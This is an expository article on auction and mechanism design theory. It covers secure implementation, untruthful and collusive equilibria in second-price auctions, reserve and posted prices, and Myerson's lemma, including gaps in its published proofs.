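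Saijo and colleagues think a seller should not rely on bidders to avoid the bad equilibria. They point to experiments on second-price auctions and similar procedures in which very few people revealed their true values. Their standard, secure implementation, requires that participants have dominant strategies that lead to the intended outcome and that every Nash equilibrium also lead to it.

They prove that a rule meets this standard exactly when it is DSIC and has what they call the rectangular property. This property concerns any list of true values and any list of possibly false reports. If each participant would do equally well with her listed report and with the truth while everyone else makes the listed reports, the rule must give the same outcome, including the same payments, for both lists.

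The property is necessary because reports form an equilibrium whenever each participant's report does as well for her as the truth, given the others' reports. Under a DSIC rule, the truth is a best reply to whatever the others report, so a report that does just as well is also a best reply. The property is also sufficient. In any equilibrium, each participant's report does at least as well as the truth, because otherwise she would switch. Under a DSIC rule it can't do better, so she is indifferent between the two, and the property guarantees the right outcome.

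The second-price auction fails the test. Suppose bidder 1 values the item at 10 and bidder 2 values it at 6, but they bid 0 and 15. Given bidder 2's bid of 15, bidder 1 loses and earns nothing whether she bids 0 or 10. Given bidder 1's bid of 0, bidder 2 wins at a price of 0 whether he bids 15 or 6. Each bidder is therefore indifferent between the false bid and the true one, but bidder 2 gets the item when both bid falsely and bidder 1 gets it when both bid truthfully.

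The false bids remain an equilibrium in any DSIC auction that always gives the item to the highest bidder, whatever its payment rule. Bidder 1 loses to a bid of 15 whether she bids 0 or 10, and bidder 2 beats a bid of 0 whether he bids 15 or 6. In a DSIC auction, two bids that lead to the same allocation against the same rival bids must also require the same payment, because otherwise a bidder whose value equalled the more expensive bid would do better with the cheaper one. Both bidders are therefore indifferent between their false and true bids. Saijo and colleagues prove a similar impossibility for yes-or-no public decisions. They also show that some rules for dividing a good into shares can meet the standard, because a small change in someone's report usually changes the division.

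Escudé and Sinander's lottery removes the bad equilibria only because it sometimes gives the item to someone other than the bidder who values it most, so the auction is slightly less efficient.

### When bidders do not know one another's values

Bidder 2's bid of 15 is easier to justify when he knows that bidder 1's value is only 10. Blume and Heidhues (2004), in *All equilibria of the Vickrey auction*, found every equilibrium for three or more bidders whose values are private and independent. Blume, Heidhues and colleagues (2006), in *All Nash Equilibria of the Multi-Unit Vickrey Auction*, extended the analysis to several identical items. With a single item, each untruthful equilibrium has a threshold and one aggressive bidder. Everyone whose value is above the threshold bids truthfully. Anyone whose value is below it bids zero, except the aggressive bidder, who bids the threshold.

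Suppose values lie between 0 and 20, the threshold is 12 and three bidders have values of 3, 11 and 8. The first bidder, the aggressive one, bids 12 and the others bid zero, so he wins for nothing even though he values the item least. To beat him, the second bidder would have to pay 12, more than her value of 11. Bidding his true value of 3 would be no better for the aggressive bidder, because his rivals' bids are either zero or at least 12. In an extreme version, the threshold is so high that one bidder always wins and the others always bid zero.

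These equilibria don't depend on bidders being mistaken about one another's values. Blume and colleagues point out that no bidder would want to change their bid even after learning all the values, and that the threshold equilibria remain equilibria when the distribution of values changes. However, these equilibria do depend on the aggressive bidder taking part. If he drops out, the bidders who were bidding zero have good reason to bid their values.

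A binding minimum price leaves truthful bidding as the only equilibrium for bidders whose values exceed it. Suppose the seller in the example will not accept less than 1. The aggressive bidder no longer wants to bid 12 when his value is 0.50, because he would pay at least 1 if he won. His rivals then have a reason to bid whenever their values are above 1, since they may win at that price. Once they bid between 1 and 12, bidding 12 could make him pay more than his value even when that value is above 1, so the original bids are no longer an equilibrium.

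This remedy relies on bidders being uncertain about each other's values. When the bidders know that their values are 10 and 6, a minimum price of 1 does not remove the equilibrium with bids of 0 and 15. Bidder 2 pays 1 and gains 5. The seller would need a minimum price above 6 to keep him out.

### Bidding rings

Blume and colleagues call the untruthful equilibria collusive because someone sometimes wins at a price of zero. Bidders can also collude deliberately. Vickrey's proof does not rule this out, because dominance concerns one bidder changing her own bid while the others' bids stay fixed, and a ring of colluding bidders changes several bids together.

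Suppose three bidders have values of 10, 8 and 5. If all bid truthfully, the first wins and pays 8. If the first two agree that the second will not bid, the first pays only 5, and they can share the 3 saved. Graham and Marshall (1987), in *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions*, explain that a ring of colluding bidders gains only when it includes the bidders with the two highest values. A ring of the bidders with values 10 and 5 would save nothing, since the outsider's bid of 8 would still set the price.

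Collusion is easier to sustain here than in a first-price auction, because the ring's chosen bidder still bids her full value. If the member with value 8 broke the agreement, he would have to outbid her 10, and he would lose 2 by paying 10 for the item. In a first-price auction, the ring profits only if its chosen bidder lowers her bid, which lets other members outbid her profitably. If the outsider has bid 4 and she bids 4.01, the other member can bid 4.02 and gain 3.98. Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, study a ring that can arrange payments among its members but can't control their bids. They prove that such a ring can stop its members from competing with one another in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price one.

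The ring also has to find out which member has the highest value, and members may lie about their values. Graham and Marshall describe a scheme that solves this problem with a second-price auction inside the ring. An outside organiser first pays every member a fixed sum. The members then report their values, and only the one with the highest report bids seriously in the main auction. If she wins, she pays the seller the auction price. If the second-highest report in the ring exceeds that price, she also pays the organiser the difference.

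In the example she pays 5 to the seller and 3 to the organiser. Her total is 8, the same as she would have paid without the ring, so she has the same reason as before to report her true value. The organiser uses the money it collects this way to pay the members, and breaks even on average. If three bidders' values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 20, and there is no minimum price, each member receives about 0.83 in a two-person ring and 3.33 if all three join. Graham and Marshall prove that a member's expected payoff always rises with the size of the ring, so the best ring for its members includes everyone.

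Under this scheme the item still goes to the person who values it most, and the seller bears the cost of the collusion. Vickrey worried about a cruder version, in which the winner and a corrupt sales agent bribe the second-highest bidder to keep quiet so they can set the price at the third-highest bid. He thought this would be a serious disadvantage of his method if nobody could prevent it.

Rings seem to be common, at least in ascending auctions. One retired auctioneer told Graham and Marshall that in 40 years he had never attended an auction without one. *Collusion through communication in auctions* found that, in experiments with two bidders, letting them talk beforehand greatly changed their bids and the results, even though nothing they said was binding.

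Sellers can respond by raising the minimum price, and Graham and Marshall find that the best minimum rises with the number of bidders in the ring. Marshall and Marx show in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* that the way a seller registers bidders and releases information during the auction can prevent some kinds of collusion or unintentionally make them easier.

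## Posted prices and reserve prices, where truthful bidding is only never worse

If only one bidder enters a second-price auction, there is no second bid to set the price, so she gets the item for free. A seller who expects this can fix a price p beforehand and sell at p if the bid is at least p. This is a posted price, as in a shop, except that the buyer names a number instead of saying yes or no.

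A buyer with value v gets v − p if she buys and 0 if she doesn't. If she bids v, she buys when v is above p and doesn't buy when v is below p, so she always gets the larger payoff. If v equals p, both payoffs are zero. The rule is therefore DSIC.

But any other bid on the same side of the posted price p as the buyer's value does just as well. At a price of 10, a buyer with value 12 gets the same result by bidding 11 or 500, and a buyer with value 7 gets the same result with any bid below 10. There are no rivals whose bids could make truthful bidding strictly better than these alternatives, so it is very weakly dominant but not weakly dominant.

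Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, calls such extra choices duplicate dominant strategies. Any two dominant strategies earn a bidder the same payoff against every rival bid profile, because each is at least as good as the other. Her choice between them can therefore harm only other people.

The Ethereum blockchain replaced a first-price auction with a posted price after users became frustrated at having to bid strategically. Ganesh and colleagues describe the ideal form of the new rule, EIP-1559. Market activity sets a price p in advance, and every user who bids more than p pays p and has her transaction processed. If the price is 10 and there is room for everyone, a user who values her transaction at 12 gets the same result whether she bids 12 or 500. But when demand exceeds the available space, the rule becomes a first-price auction with p as the minimum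 bid, and she could pay 500 if she bids 500.

### Bids that never affect the bidder

A seller could collect bids after deciding to give the item to a particular bidder for free. The bids then don't affect the outcome, so each bidder gets the same payoff whatever they bid, and the rule satisfies the DSIC inequality.

A choice can make no difference to the person making it and still matter to others. Narahari (2012), in *Dominant Strategy Equilibria*, describes farmers who each decide whether to keep a sheep. A sheep earns its owner 1 and does damage of 5, which all the farmers share equally. With five farmers, the owner's share of the damage is 1, the same as his earnings from the sheep, so he does equally well with or without it, whatever the others do. Both choices are therefore very weakly dominant. But each sheep lowers the payoff of the other four farmers by 1 each. Everyone gets 0 if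 nobody keeps a sheep and −4 if everybody does.

An auction can have the same problem. Suppose the seller offers the item to bidder 1 at a price equal to bidder 2's bid, and bidder 1 buys if her bid is at least that high. Bidder 1 faces the same choice as in a second-price auction with one rival, so her truthful bid is weakly dominant. Bidder 2 never gets the item and never pays anything, so every bid gives him the same payoff.

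Suppose bidder 1 values the item at 10 and bidder 2 values it at 6. If both bid truthfully, the seller receives 6. If bidder 2 bids 0 instead, the seller receives nothing. If he bids 9.90, the seller receives 9.90, and if he bids 11, the item stays unsold. Bidder 2 has no reason to prefer one result over another, and bidder 1 could pay him a cent to bid 0. Both bidders are using dominant strategies in every case here, whereas the untruthful equilibria of the second-price auction require somebody to make a weakly dominated bid.

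The seller could even make bidder 1 buy at bidder 2's price, regardless of what bidder 1 bids. This rule is still DSIC because neither bidder can affect their own result. It is not individually rational, since bidder 1 might have to pay 15 for something she values at 10.

### Second-price auctions with a reserve

In a second-price auction with a reserve price r, the highest bidder wins only if she bids at least r, and she then pays the higher of r and the second-highest bid. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Optimal Auctions*, list the three possible results with two bidders: no sale if both bid below r, a sale at r if only one bids above it, and a sale at the lower bid if both do. They note that truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy.

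*Optimal Reserve Price for Online Ads Trading Based on Inventory Identification* (2017) explains that, with a reserve price r, the winner pays what she would if the seller had bid r. The proof for the ordinary second-price auction therefore still applies, with r as one more rival bid. A bidder has to beat the larger of r and the highest rival bid, and her own bid can't change that price.

The proof fails if r depends on her bid. Ganesh and colleagues study a blockchain auction with encrypted bids, in which the operator who selects the transactions also sets the reserve. Because he can't read the bids when he sets the reserve, users should still bid their values. An operator who could read them might set the reserve just under the highest bid, and the winner would then pay almost her full bid.

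Whether other bids do equally well depends on whether the bidder's value is above or below the reserve. The next table shows the utility of a bidder with value 6 when the reserve is 8.

| Her bid | Highest rival bid 3 | Highest rival bid 8.50 | Highest rival bid 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | −2 | −2.50 | 0 |

Every bid below 8 loses, whatever the rivals do, so they all do as well as the truthful bid. Bids of 8 or more can win, but only at a price above her value. For any value below r, the dominant bids are those below r. For a value of exactly r, they are r and anything less.

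When a bidder's value is above r, bidding truthfully is her only dominant strategy. As in an auction without a reserve, any other bid does worse than the truthful one when the highest rival bid is halfway between the two. Suppose the reserve is 8 and her value is 10. If she bids 5 and the highest rival bid is 7.50, she gains nothing, but a truthful bid would have won the item at 8 and gained her 2.

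### Threshold prices and gaps

The same reasoning covers any rule without lotteries in which the rivals' bids set a threshold price t for each bidder. She wins and pays t if she bids more than t, and loses and pays nothing if she bids less. For some rival bids there may be no threshold, because she always loses or always wins at a price set by those bids. Nisan proves in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* that every DSIC rule without lotteries has this form if losers pay nothing.

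Suppose bids and values come from the same range, and a bidder with value v considers bidding z instead of v. If the threshold t lies strictly between v and z, only one of the two bids wins, and the truthful bid's payoff is higher by |v − t|. So if every interval of possible values contains a threshold set by some rival bid profile, each untruthful bid does worse than the truthful one against some profile, and the strictness requirement holds for all values.

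Suppose some interval contains no threshold, and both the true value v and another bid z lie inside it. Against any rival bids, v and z either both win at the same price or both lose, so they give the bidder the same payoff. The condition is therefore necessary as well as sufficient.

| Rule | Threshold prices | Bids as good as the truthful one |
|---|---|---|
| Posted price p | Only p | All on the same side of p as her value |
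| Free gift to a named bidder | None | All |
| Sale at bidder 2's bid: bidder 1 | Every price | Only the truthful one |
| Sale at bidder 2's bid: bidder 2 | None | All |
| Second-price auction with reserve r | r and every higher price | Only the truthful one if her value is above r; all bids below r if her value is below r |

Gaps can also appear above a reserve. *A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices* (2016) compares two second-price auctions in which each bidder has her own reserve. With "lazy" reserves, the seller considers only the highest bidder and keeps the item if her bid is below her reserve. With "eager" reserves, the seller first removes everyone who bid below their own reserve, then sells to the highest remaining bidder. The winner pays the larger of her reserve and the second-highest bid, counting only the remaining bids under the eager rule. Both auctions are DSIC.

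Suppose Ann's reserve is 6 and her only rival, Ben, has a reserve of 12. Under the eager rule, Ben's bid counts only if it is at least 12, so Ann's threshold is either 6 or at least 12. If she values the item at 8, bidding 7 or 11 always gives her the same result as bidding 8. Under the lazy rule, if Ben bids 9, Ann's threshold is 9 and she would lose 1 by bidding 11. Every other untruthful bid also does worse than bidding 8 for some bid by Ben.

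### When ties affect other people

With one reserve r for everybody, the ties are almost harmless. A bid below r can't win or change what a winner pays, because any winner pays at least r. The exception is a bidder whose value equals r. She is indifferent between buying at that price and not buying, but her choice can affect the seller's revenue.

Lazy personal reserves are less safe because a bidder can block a sale to someone else without lowering her own payoff. Suppose Ann's reserve is 6 and her value is 4, while Ben's reserve is 3 and he bids his value of 5. If Ann bids 4, Ben wins, pays 4 and gains 1. If she bids 5.50, hers is the highest bid but is below her reserve, so the seller keeps the item and Ben gets nothing. Ann earns zero with any bid below 6. Under the eager rule, the seller would have removed either of Ann's bids, and Ben would have won and paid 3.

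Zhang's version of the second-price auction has a similar flaw. It allows only whole-dollar bids and makes no sale when the highest bids tie. If a bidder values the item at $3, bids of $3 and $4 are both dominant. Her own result differs only when the highest rival bid is $3, in which case bidding $3 gets her nothing and bidding $4 gets her the item for $3, which is what it is worth to her. But if her only rival bids $4, he buys the item for $3 if she bids $3 and gets nothing if she bids $4.

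Saijo and colleagues give an exact test for such harm, a condition they call weak non-bossiness. If a participant can sometimes change the outcome by switching from a truthful report to a false one, the switch must also change her own payoff for at least one set of reports by the others. They prove that a DSIC sealed-bid rule passes this test exactly when every one of its dominant-strategy equilibria gives the intended outcome.

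The test is sufficient because a false report that sometimes changes the outcome can't be dominant. By weak non-bossiness, such a report gives the participant a different payoff from the truth against some reports by the others, and by the DSIC inequality that payoff must be lower. The sale at bidder 2's price fails the test because bidder 2 can change the price without ever affecting his own payoff. The second-price auction without a reserve passes.

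The second-price auction fails a stronger test, non-bossiness, which requires that any bidder who changes the outcome by changing her report also changes her own payoff, with the other bidders' reports held fixed. It fails because a losing bidder can raise the winner's price without changing her own payoff. *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* (2019) studies people who don't always play their dominant strategies, and finds that non-bossy DSIC rules are the ones that avoid bad equilibria whatever the participants' prior beliefs.

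Even when an untruthful bid leaves the sale unchanged, it can mislead a seller who uses the bids as market research. A buyer who bids 500 against a posted price of 10 reveals only that she is willing to pay 10. A seller deciding whether to lower a reserve of 8 would like to know how many bidders value the item at 7, but those bidders lose whether they bid 7 or 1, so they have no incentive to bid their true value.

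### Ways to break the ties

Some ties between truthful bidding and other strategies disappear if the seller asks bidders for less information. A buyer facing a posted price can just accept or refuse it, and bidders who value an item below the reserve can choose not to bid. This doesn't work for the sale at bidder 2's price, because the seller needs bidder 2's bid to set the price.

The seller could instead add a clause to that sale: if bidder 1 bids zero, the seller draws a price at random from the range of possible values and sells to bidder 2 at that price if he has bid at least that much. Bidder 2 would then sometimes miss a bargain or buy at a loss if he bid anything but his value, so his truthful bid becomes weakly dominant. But bidder 1 has no reason to bid zero if the item is worth anything to her, and while she bids her value, any bid by bidder 2 is still a best reply. The clause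 therefore satisfies the strictness requirement but gives bidder 2 little incentive to bid truthfully. Saijo and colleagues cite Repullo's related 1985 proof that when a rule needs a more complicated procedure to make all its dominant-strategy equilibria correct, that procedure still has bad Nash equilibria.

A random price gives a buyer a real incentive to report truthfully if she expects it to apply sometimes. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, use such a price to make truthful reporting strictly dominant. Suppose buyers' values are whole dollars from 0 to 10, and the seller draws one of the ten prices $0.50, $1.50, …, $9.50 with equal probability. Each buyer must buy if her report is above the price and go without if it is below. A buyer with a value of $6 who reports $4 misses gains of $1.50 and $0.50 at prices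 of $4.50 and $5.50, which costs her 20 cents on average. Misreporting by $1 costs her 5 cents on average.

If the seller does this one time in ten, even the smallest lie costs half a cent on average. The rest of the time, the seller can use a rule that is not DSIC, as long as lying under that rule never gains anyone more than half a cent. Nissim and colleagues use a rule under which each report has very little influence on the result. They point out that such a rule alone makes every report almost as good as any other, so truthful reporting may have no special advantage. Adding the random draw makes truthful reporting strictly best, and the shortfall from the ideal result shrinks roughly in proportion to √(ln n / n) as the number of participants n grows.

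### Why most theorems use only the inequality

The case for requiring strictness is strongest when a bidder's choice between equally good bids changes other people's results. *Optimal Nash Equilibria for Bandwidth Allocation* (2019), a study of sharing network capacity, warns that a strategy-proof rule can have "bad dominant strategy equilibria" and proves that its own mechanism has none. Most theorems don't require strictness. Nisan's definition of implementation requires only that some dominant-strategy equilibrium give the intended outcome, though he mentions two stronger versions, in which every such equilibrium must do so or only one may exist. Narahari writes that mechanism design often uses very weak dominance.

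One reason not to require strictness is that it would rule out posted prices and reserves, including the reserves that sellers use to maximize revenue, even where the ties hurt nobody. Zhang gives a similar reason for not insisting on a unique dominant strategy.

Requiring truthful bidding to be strictly best can also leave a seller without a revenue-maximizing rule. Suppose there is one buyer, whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. A posted price of 10 earns 5 on average, the most any DSIC rule can earn if the buyer is free to walk away. To stop other bids from tying with the truthful one, the seller can replace this price, with probability δ, by a secret price drawn uniformly from 0 to 20. The secret price earns only 3.33 on average, so expected revenue falls to 5 − 1.67δ. Any positive δ makes the truthful bid strictly best, and a smaller δ always earns more, but the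 ties return at δ = 0, so no rule that meets the strictness requirement earns the full 5.

Requiring strictness would also make the proofs harder, because the revelation principle doesn't preserve it. The weak inequality is more useful for impossibility results, because if no rule satisfies it, no rule can satisfy the strict requirement either.

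## Which single-item rules make truthful bidding dominant

Threshold prices describe every DSIC rule that chooses the winner without randomness and charges losers nothing. But a seller may also want to use a lottery, favour some bidders over others or charge an entry fee. A two-part theorem covers all of these cases.

- A seller can find payments that make an allocation rule DSIC exactly when the rule is monotone, which means that raising a bid never lowers the bidder's chance of winning.
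- Those payments are the only ones that work, apart from an amount for each bidder that does not depend on her own bid.

The theorem applies when a single number describes each bidder's value. Sales of several different items need a more complicated condition.

*Myerson's Lemma* (Goldner, 2023) gives a simple example of a non-monotone rule, which awards the item to the second-highest bidder. Suppose the rivals bid 12 and 6, so a bid of 10 wins and a bid of 13 loses. A bidder with value 10 must not gain by bidding 13, so winning can cost at most 10 more than losing. A bidder with value 13 must not gain by bidding 10, so winning must cost at least 13 more than losing. No payments satisfy both conditions.

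### Why the rule must be monotone

The general proof uses the same two comparisons. Hold the rival bids fixed, and write x(z) for the bidder's chance of winning and p(z) for her payment when she bids z. If the rule uses a lottery, p(z) is her average payment. Take any two possible values y and z, with y smaller than z. A bidder with value z must not gain by bidding y, and a bidder with value y must not gain by bidding z:

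z · x(z) − p(z) ≥ z · x(y) − p(y)

y · x(y) − p(y) ≥ y · x(z) − p(z).

When we add these inequalities, the payments cancel and leave

(z − y) · (x(z) − x(y)) ≥ 0.

Since z − y is positive, x(z) must be at least x(y). The same argument applies to every bidder and every rival bid profile, so the allocation rule is monotone.

### What the payments must be

The two inequalities also determine the payments. Let u(z) = z · x(z) − p(z), the utility of a truthful bidder with value z. In terms of u, the inequalities become

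(z − y) · x(y) ≤ u(z) − u(y) ≤ (z − y) · x(z).

So when a bidder's value rises slightly, her utility rises by about that amount times her chance of winning.

To find the total rise between a value of 0 and a value of v, divide this range into m equal steps and add up the inequalities for all the steps. The left side becomes the area of a row of rectangles that fit under the graph of x, and the right side becomes the area of a row that covers it. The two areas differ by (v/m) · (x(v) − x(0)), which shrinks to zero as m grows. Both therefore approach the area under the graph, and so

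u(v) = u(0) + ∫₀ᵛ x(z) dz.

Since u(0) = −p(0), this gives the payment formula

p(v) = p(0) + v · x(v) − ∫₀ᵛ x(z) dz.

The allocation rule determines everything on the right-hand side except p(0), the amount the bidder would pay if she bid zero. This amount can be an entry fee or depend on the rivals' bids, but it cannot depend on her own bid. If p(0) is never positive, the auction is also individually rational, at least on average over any lottery it uses, because a truthful bidder's utility is −p(0) when her value is zero and never falls as her value rises.

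The formula is easier to remember as areas on the graph of x. If p(0) is zero, the bidder's utility is the area under the graph from 0 to v, and her payment is the rest of the rectangle of width v and height x(v).

### Why these payments work

It remains to show that a monotone rule with these payments is always DSIC. If a bidder with value v bids b, the formula makes her utility

−p(0) + ∫₀ᵇ x(z) dz + (v − b) · x(b).

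Bidding v instead gives her −p(0) + ∫₀ᵛ x(z) dz. The truthful bid is therefore better by

∫ᵇᵛ x(z) dz − (v − b) · x(b),

where the integral runs from b to v. If b is below v, the chance of winning is at least x(b) throughout that range, so the integral is at least (v − b) · x(b). If b is above v, the chance is at most x(b) throughout the range. The integral now runs backwards and counts as negative, but its size is at most (b − v) · x(b), so the difference is again zero or more. No bid does better than the truthful one. The difference is exactly zero when the chance of winning is constant between the two bids, which is how the ties under posted prices arise.

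Nisan proves an equivalent description that shows why bidders have no reason to lie. The rivals' bids fix the price a bidder would pay for each possible result. The seller then chooses the result that is best, at those prices, for someone with the value she reported, so if she reports her true value, she gets the result she would have chosen herself.

### Rules with a certain winner

Without lotteries, a bidder's chance of winning is either 0 or 1. If the rule is monotone, the chance can change only once as she raises her bid, from 0 to 1 at the threshold price t. The area under the graph up to a winning bid b is then b − t. If p(0) is zero, the formula gives a payment of b − (b − t) = t, so the winner pays her threshold price whatever she bid.

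The next table uses this result to check several rules. The bidder bids 15, and her rivals bid 12 and 6.

| Rule | Her threshold price | Her payment | DSIC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 12 | 15 | No |
| Second-price | 12 | 12 | Yes |
| Third-price | 12 | 6 | No |
| Second-price with a reserve of 13 | 13 | 13 | Yes |

The first-price, second-price and third-price auctions have the same allocation rule and therefore the same threshold prices, so at most one of them can be DSIC. A first-price winner usually pays more than her threshold, and a third-price winner usually pays less.

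A monotone rule does not have to give the item to the highest bidder. Suppose a seller wants to help a small firm compete with a large one and counts the small firm's bid double. If the small firm bids 6 and the large firm bids 10, the small firm wins because its bid counts as 12. It could have won with any bid above 5, so it pays 5. If it bids 4 instead, the large firm wins and pays 8. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy for both firms. The same pricing method works with any scoring system in which a higher bid always earns a higher score, including the virtual values that a revenue-maximizing seller uses.

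### A rule with a lottery

Suppose a bidder's chance of winning is 0 if she bids below 2, 1/2 if she bids from 2 to 6, and 1 if she bids above 6. Suppose also that she pays nothing if she bids zero. This rule is monotone, so the formula gives payments that make it DSIC.

A bidder with value 8 who bids truthfully is certain to win. The area under the graph up to 8 is 4 · ½ + 2 · 1 = 4, so she pays 8 − 4 = 4. We get the same payment by multiplying each increase in her chance of winning by the bid where it occurs and adding the results, which gives 2 · ½ + 6 · ½ = 1 + 3 = 4.

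In Nisan's terms, the menu offers no chance of winning for 0, a half chance for 1 and a certain win for 4. The table shows a bidder's average utility from each option at three different values.

| Her value | Bid below 2 | Bid from 2 to 6 | Bid above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.50 | −3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

In every row, the truthful bid gives the largest number.

The formula also works when the chance of winning rises smoothly. Consider a raffle in which two bidders each win with a probability equal to their share of the total bids. If the rival bids 10, a bid of b wins with probability b/(b + 10). A bidder with value 10 who bids truthfully has a half chance, and the formula sets her payment at

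10 · ½ − ∫₀¹⁰ z/(z + 10) dz = 5 − (10 − 10 ln 2) ≈ 1.93.

That leaves her an average gain of about 3.07. If she bid 9 instead, she would pay less but win less often, and her average gain would fall by about 0.01. If she bid truthfully in an ordinary raffle, where her bid is the amount she spends on tickets, she would pay 10 and lose 5 on average.

### Truthful for every draw or only on average

The seller can run the lottery in more than one way and still give chances of 0, one half and 1. One way is to toss a coin to choose a secret posted price of 2 or 6. A bidder with value 8 then pays 2 or 6 with equal chance, which averages 4. The seller can instead sell tickets. A bidder who bids from 2 to 6 pays 1, win or lose, for a half chance of getting the item, and a bidder who bids above 6 pays 4 and gets the item for certain.

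With the coin, truthful bidding is best whichever price comes up, because both posted prices are DSIC. Nisan calls such a rule incentive compatible "in the universal sense", whereas the ticket method is incentive compatible only "in expectation". If a bidder with value 8 knew beforehand that the half-chance ticket would win, she would bid between 2 and 6 and pay 1 instead of 4.

Attitudes to risk matter for the same reason. Under the ticket method, a bidder with value 5 who bids truthfully is equally likely to gain 4 or lose 1. Her average gain is 1.50, while bidding above 6 would gain her 1 for certain. If she weighs losses three times as heavily as gains, the ticket is worth only (4 − 3)/2 = 0.50 to her, so she will overbid. Under the coin method she would have no reason to overbid, because bidding 7 instead of 5 makes no difference if the price is 2 and loses her 1 if the price is 6.

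Nisan considers truthfulness in expectation the more natural requirement for most purposes. He recommends the stronger version when bidders are not risk neutral or when the seller's random draw is not completely hidden from them. With a single buyer, a seller can always get the stronger version by drawing a secret price that a bid of b beats with probability x(b). The stronger version is safer for most sales to people, since few people are risk neutral.

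### Why only the second-price rule qualifies

Suppose the seller always gives the item to the highest bidder and charges losers nothing. Each bidder's threshold price is then the highest rival bid. If at least one rival bids more than zero, a bid of zero loses, so p(0) is zero and the winner pays the highest rival bid. The second-price auction is therefore the only DSIC auction that meets both conditions.

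The revelation principle extends this result to more elaborate procedures. For example, in an auction with several rounds where every bidder has a dominant strategy, if the bidder with the highest value always wins and losers pay nothing, the winner must pay the second-highest value.

A seller who is willing to pay losers has more options. Suppose three bidders value the item at 10, 8 and 5. The seller runs a second-price auction and then gives each bidder a rebate of one third of the second-highest bid among her rivals. The bidders with values 10 and 8 each receive 5/3, and the bidder with value 5 receives 8/3. The winner pays 8 before her rebate, and the rebates total 6, so the seller keeps 2. A bidder's own bid doesn't affect her rebate, so truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy.

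The uniqueness result came from research on public decisions. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, studied procedures that choose the decision with the highest total value and give everyone a dominant strategy. They proved that such procedures must use a kind of payment that the economist Theodore Groves had proposed, in which each person receives the total value that the others report for the chosen decision, plus an amount that does not depend on her own report.

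In an auction, the decision is who gets the item. The other bidders' total value is zero if a bidder wins and the highest rival bid, m, if she loses. If the additional amount is set at −m, she pays m when she wins and nothing when she loses, which is the second-price rule.

However, Laffont and Green's proof does not apply directly to auctions. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, pointed out that it depends on allowing a very wide range of preferences over decisions. A bidder in an auction gets no value from any result in which someone else wins. With fewer possible preferences there are fewer lies to deter, so other payment rules might also have made truthful bidding dominant.

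Holmström proved that Groves' payments remain the only ones as long as any possible preference can change smoothly into any other without passing through an impossible one. His theorem covers ordinary single-item auctions because a bidder's value can be any number in a range. If the range is 0 to 20, for example, the value can move gradually from 4 to 9 through the numbers in between.

It does not cover auctions in which values come in whole dollars. Suppose a rival bids 6 and wins ties, so a bidder must bid at least 7 to win. The seller can charge her any price from 6 to 7, because a bidder with value 7 is still willing to win and a bidder with value 6 still gains nothing by bidding more. The seller can therefore charge 7 instead of the second-highest bid.

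### Gaps in the published proofs

Computer scientists usually call the theorem about monotone rules and their payments Myerson's lemma. In *Characterization of Incentive Compatible Single-Parameter Mechanisms Revisited*, Apt and Heering (2022) examined three well-known accounts of the lemma and found that none properly proved that the payments are unique.

The oldest of the three is *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents*, a 2001 paper by Archer and Tardos about machines that compete for work and each have a private cost per unit. The rule there must run in the opposite direction, so that a machine never gets more work by announcing a higher cost. Archer and Tardos derived the payments with calculus for smooth rules and wrote that essentially the same reasoning covers rules that aren't smooth. They used diagrams to argue that the payments make truthful reporting best. Tim Roughgarden's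 2016 textbook states that the payments are unique but does not prove it.

Nisan's proof starts with bounds on the change in the payment when a bid rises from y to z:

y · (x(z) − x(y)) ≤ p(z) − p(y) ≤ z · (x(z) − x(y)).

Nisan divides these by z − y, lets z approach y to get p′(z) = z · x′(z), and then integrates. A monotone function may have jumps or corners where it has no slope, but he argues that they do not matter because the slope exists almost everywhere.

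Apt and Heering show that this step fails when x has a single jump, as it does under every rule that picks the winner without randomizing. Suppose a bidder's threshold price is 0.5. The slope of x is zero everywhere except at 0.5, so the integral of z · x′(z) gives a payment of zero, when the correct price is 0.5. The step can also fail when x has no jumps. Their second example is the Cantor function, which rises continuously from 0 to 1 even though its slope is zero almost everywhere.

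The theorem itself is still true. Apt and Heering prove it by taking two payment rules that both make the same allocation rule DSIC. Let G be the difference between them. Both rules must satisfy the bounds above, so

|G(z) − G(y)| ≤ (z − y) · (x(z) − x(y)).

So G has no jumps, and its slope is zero wherever x has no jump. If x jumps a finite number of times, G must be constant, so the two payment rules differ by a fixed amount. For rules with infinitely many jumps packed closely together, Apt and Heering use a little-known theorem about real functions from around 1930.

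A shorter way to finish the proof is to divide the range from 0 to v into m equal steps and add up the inequality over all of them. The total change in G is then at most (v/m) · (x(v) − x(0)), which shrinks to zero as m grows. This argument works for every monotone rule.

Apt and Heering accept the proofs in two economics textbooks, by Vijay Krishna and Tilman Börgers, but note that these rely on Lebesgue integration, which is more advanced. The faulty step still appears in Brown University's lecture notes *Myerson's Payment Characterization* (2025), which also integrate a slope that exists only almost everywhere. The example with a threshold of 0.5 is a counterexample to that step too.

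### What Myerson proved

The economist Roger Myerson's proof in *Optimal Auction Design* (1981) avoids this gap. He worked with the bidder's utility and added up small steps, as in the derivation above, so he never needed the slope of the allocation rule.

His lemma concerns Bayesian incentive compatibility, though, and not dominant strategies. Let Q(v) be the chance that a bidder with value v wins, averaged over the values of her truthful rivals, and let a be her lowest possible value. Myerson proved that truthful bidding is best on average exactly when Q(v) never falls as v rises and the bidder's average utility is

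U(v) = U(a) + ∫ₐᵛ Q(z) dz.

We get the dominant-strategy version by holding the rivals' bids fixed, replacing Q with x, and repeating the proof for every profile of rival bids. Each profile is like a Bayesian problem in which the bidder knows exactly what her rivals will bid.

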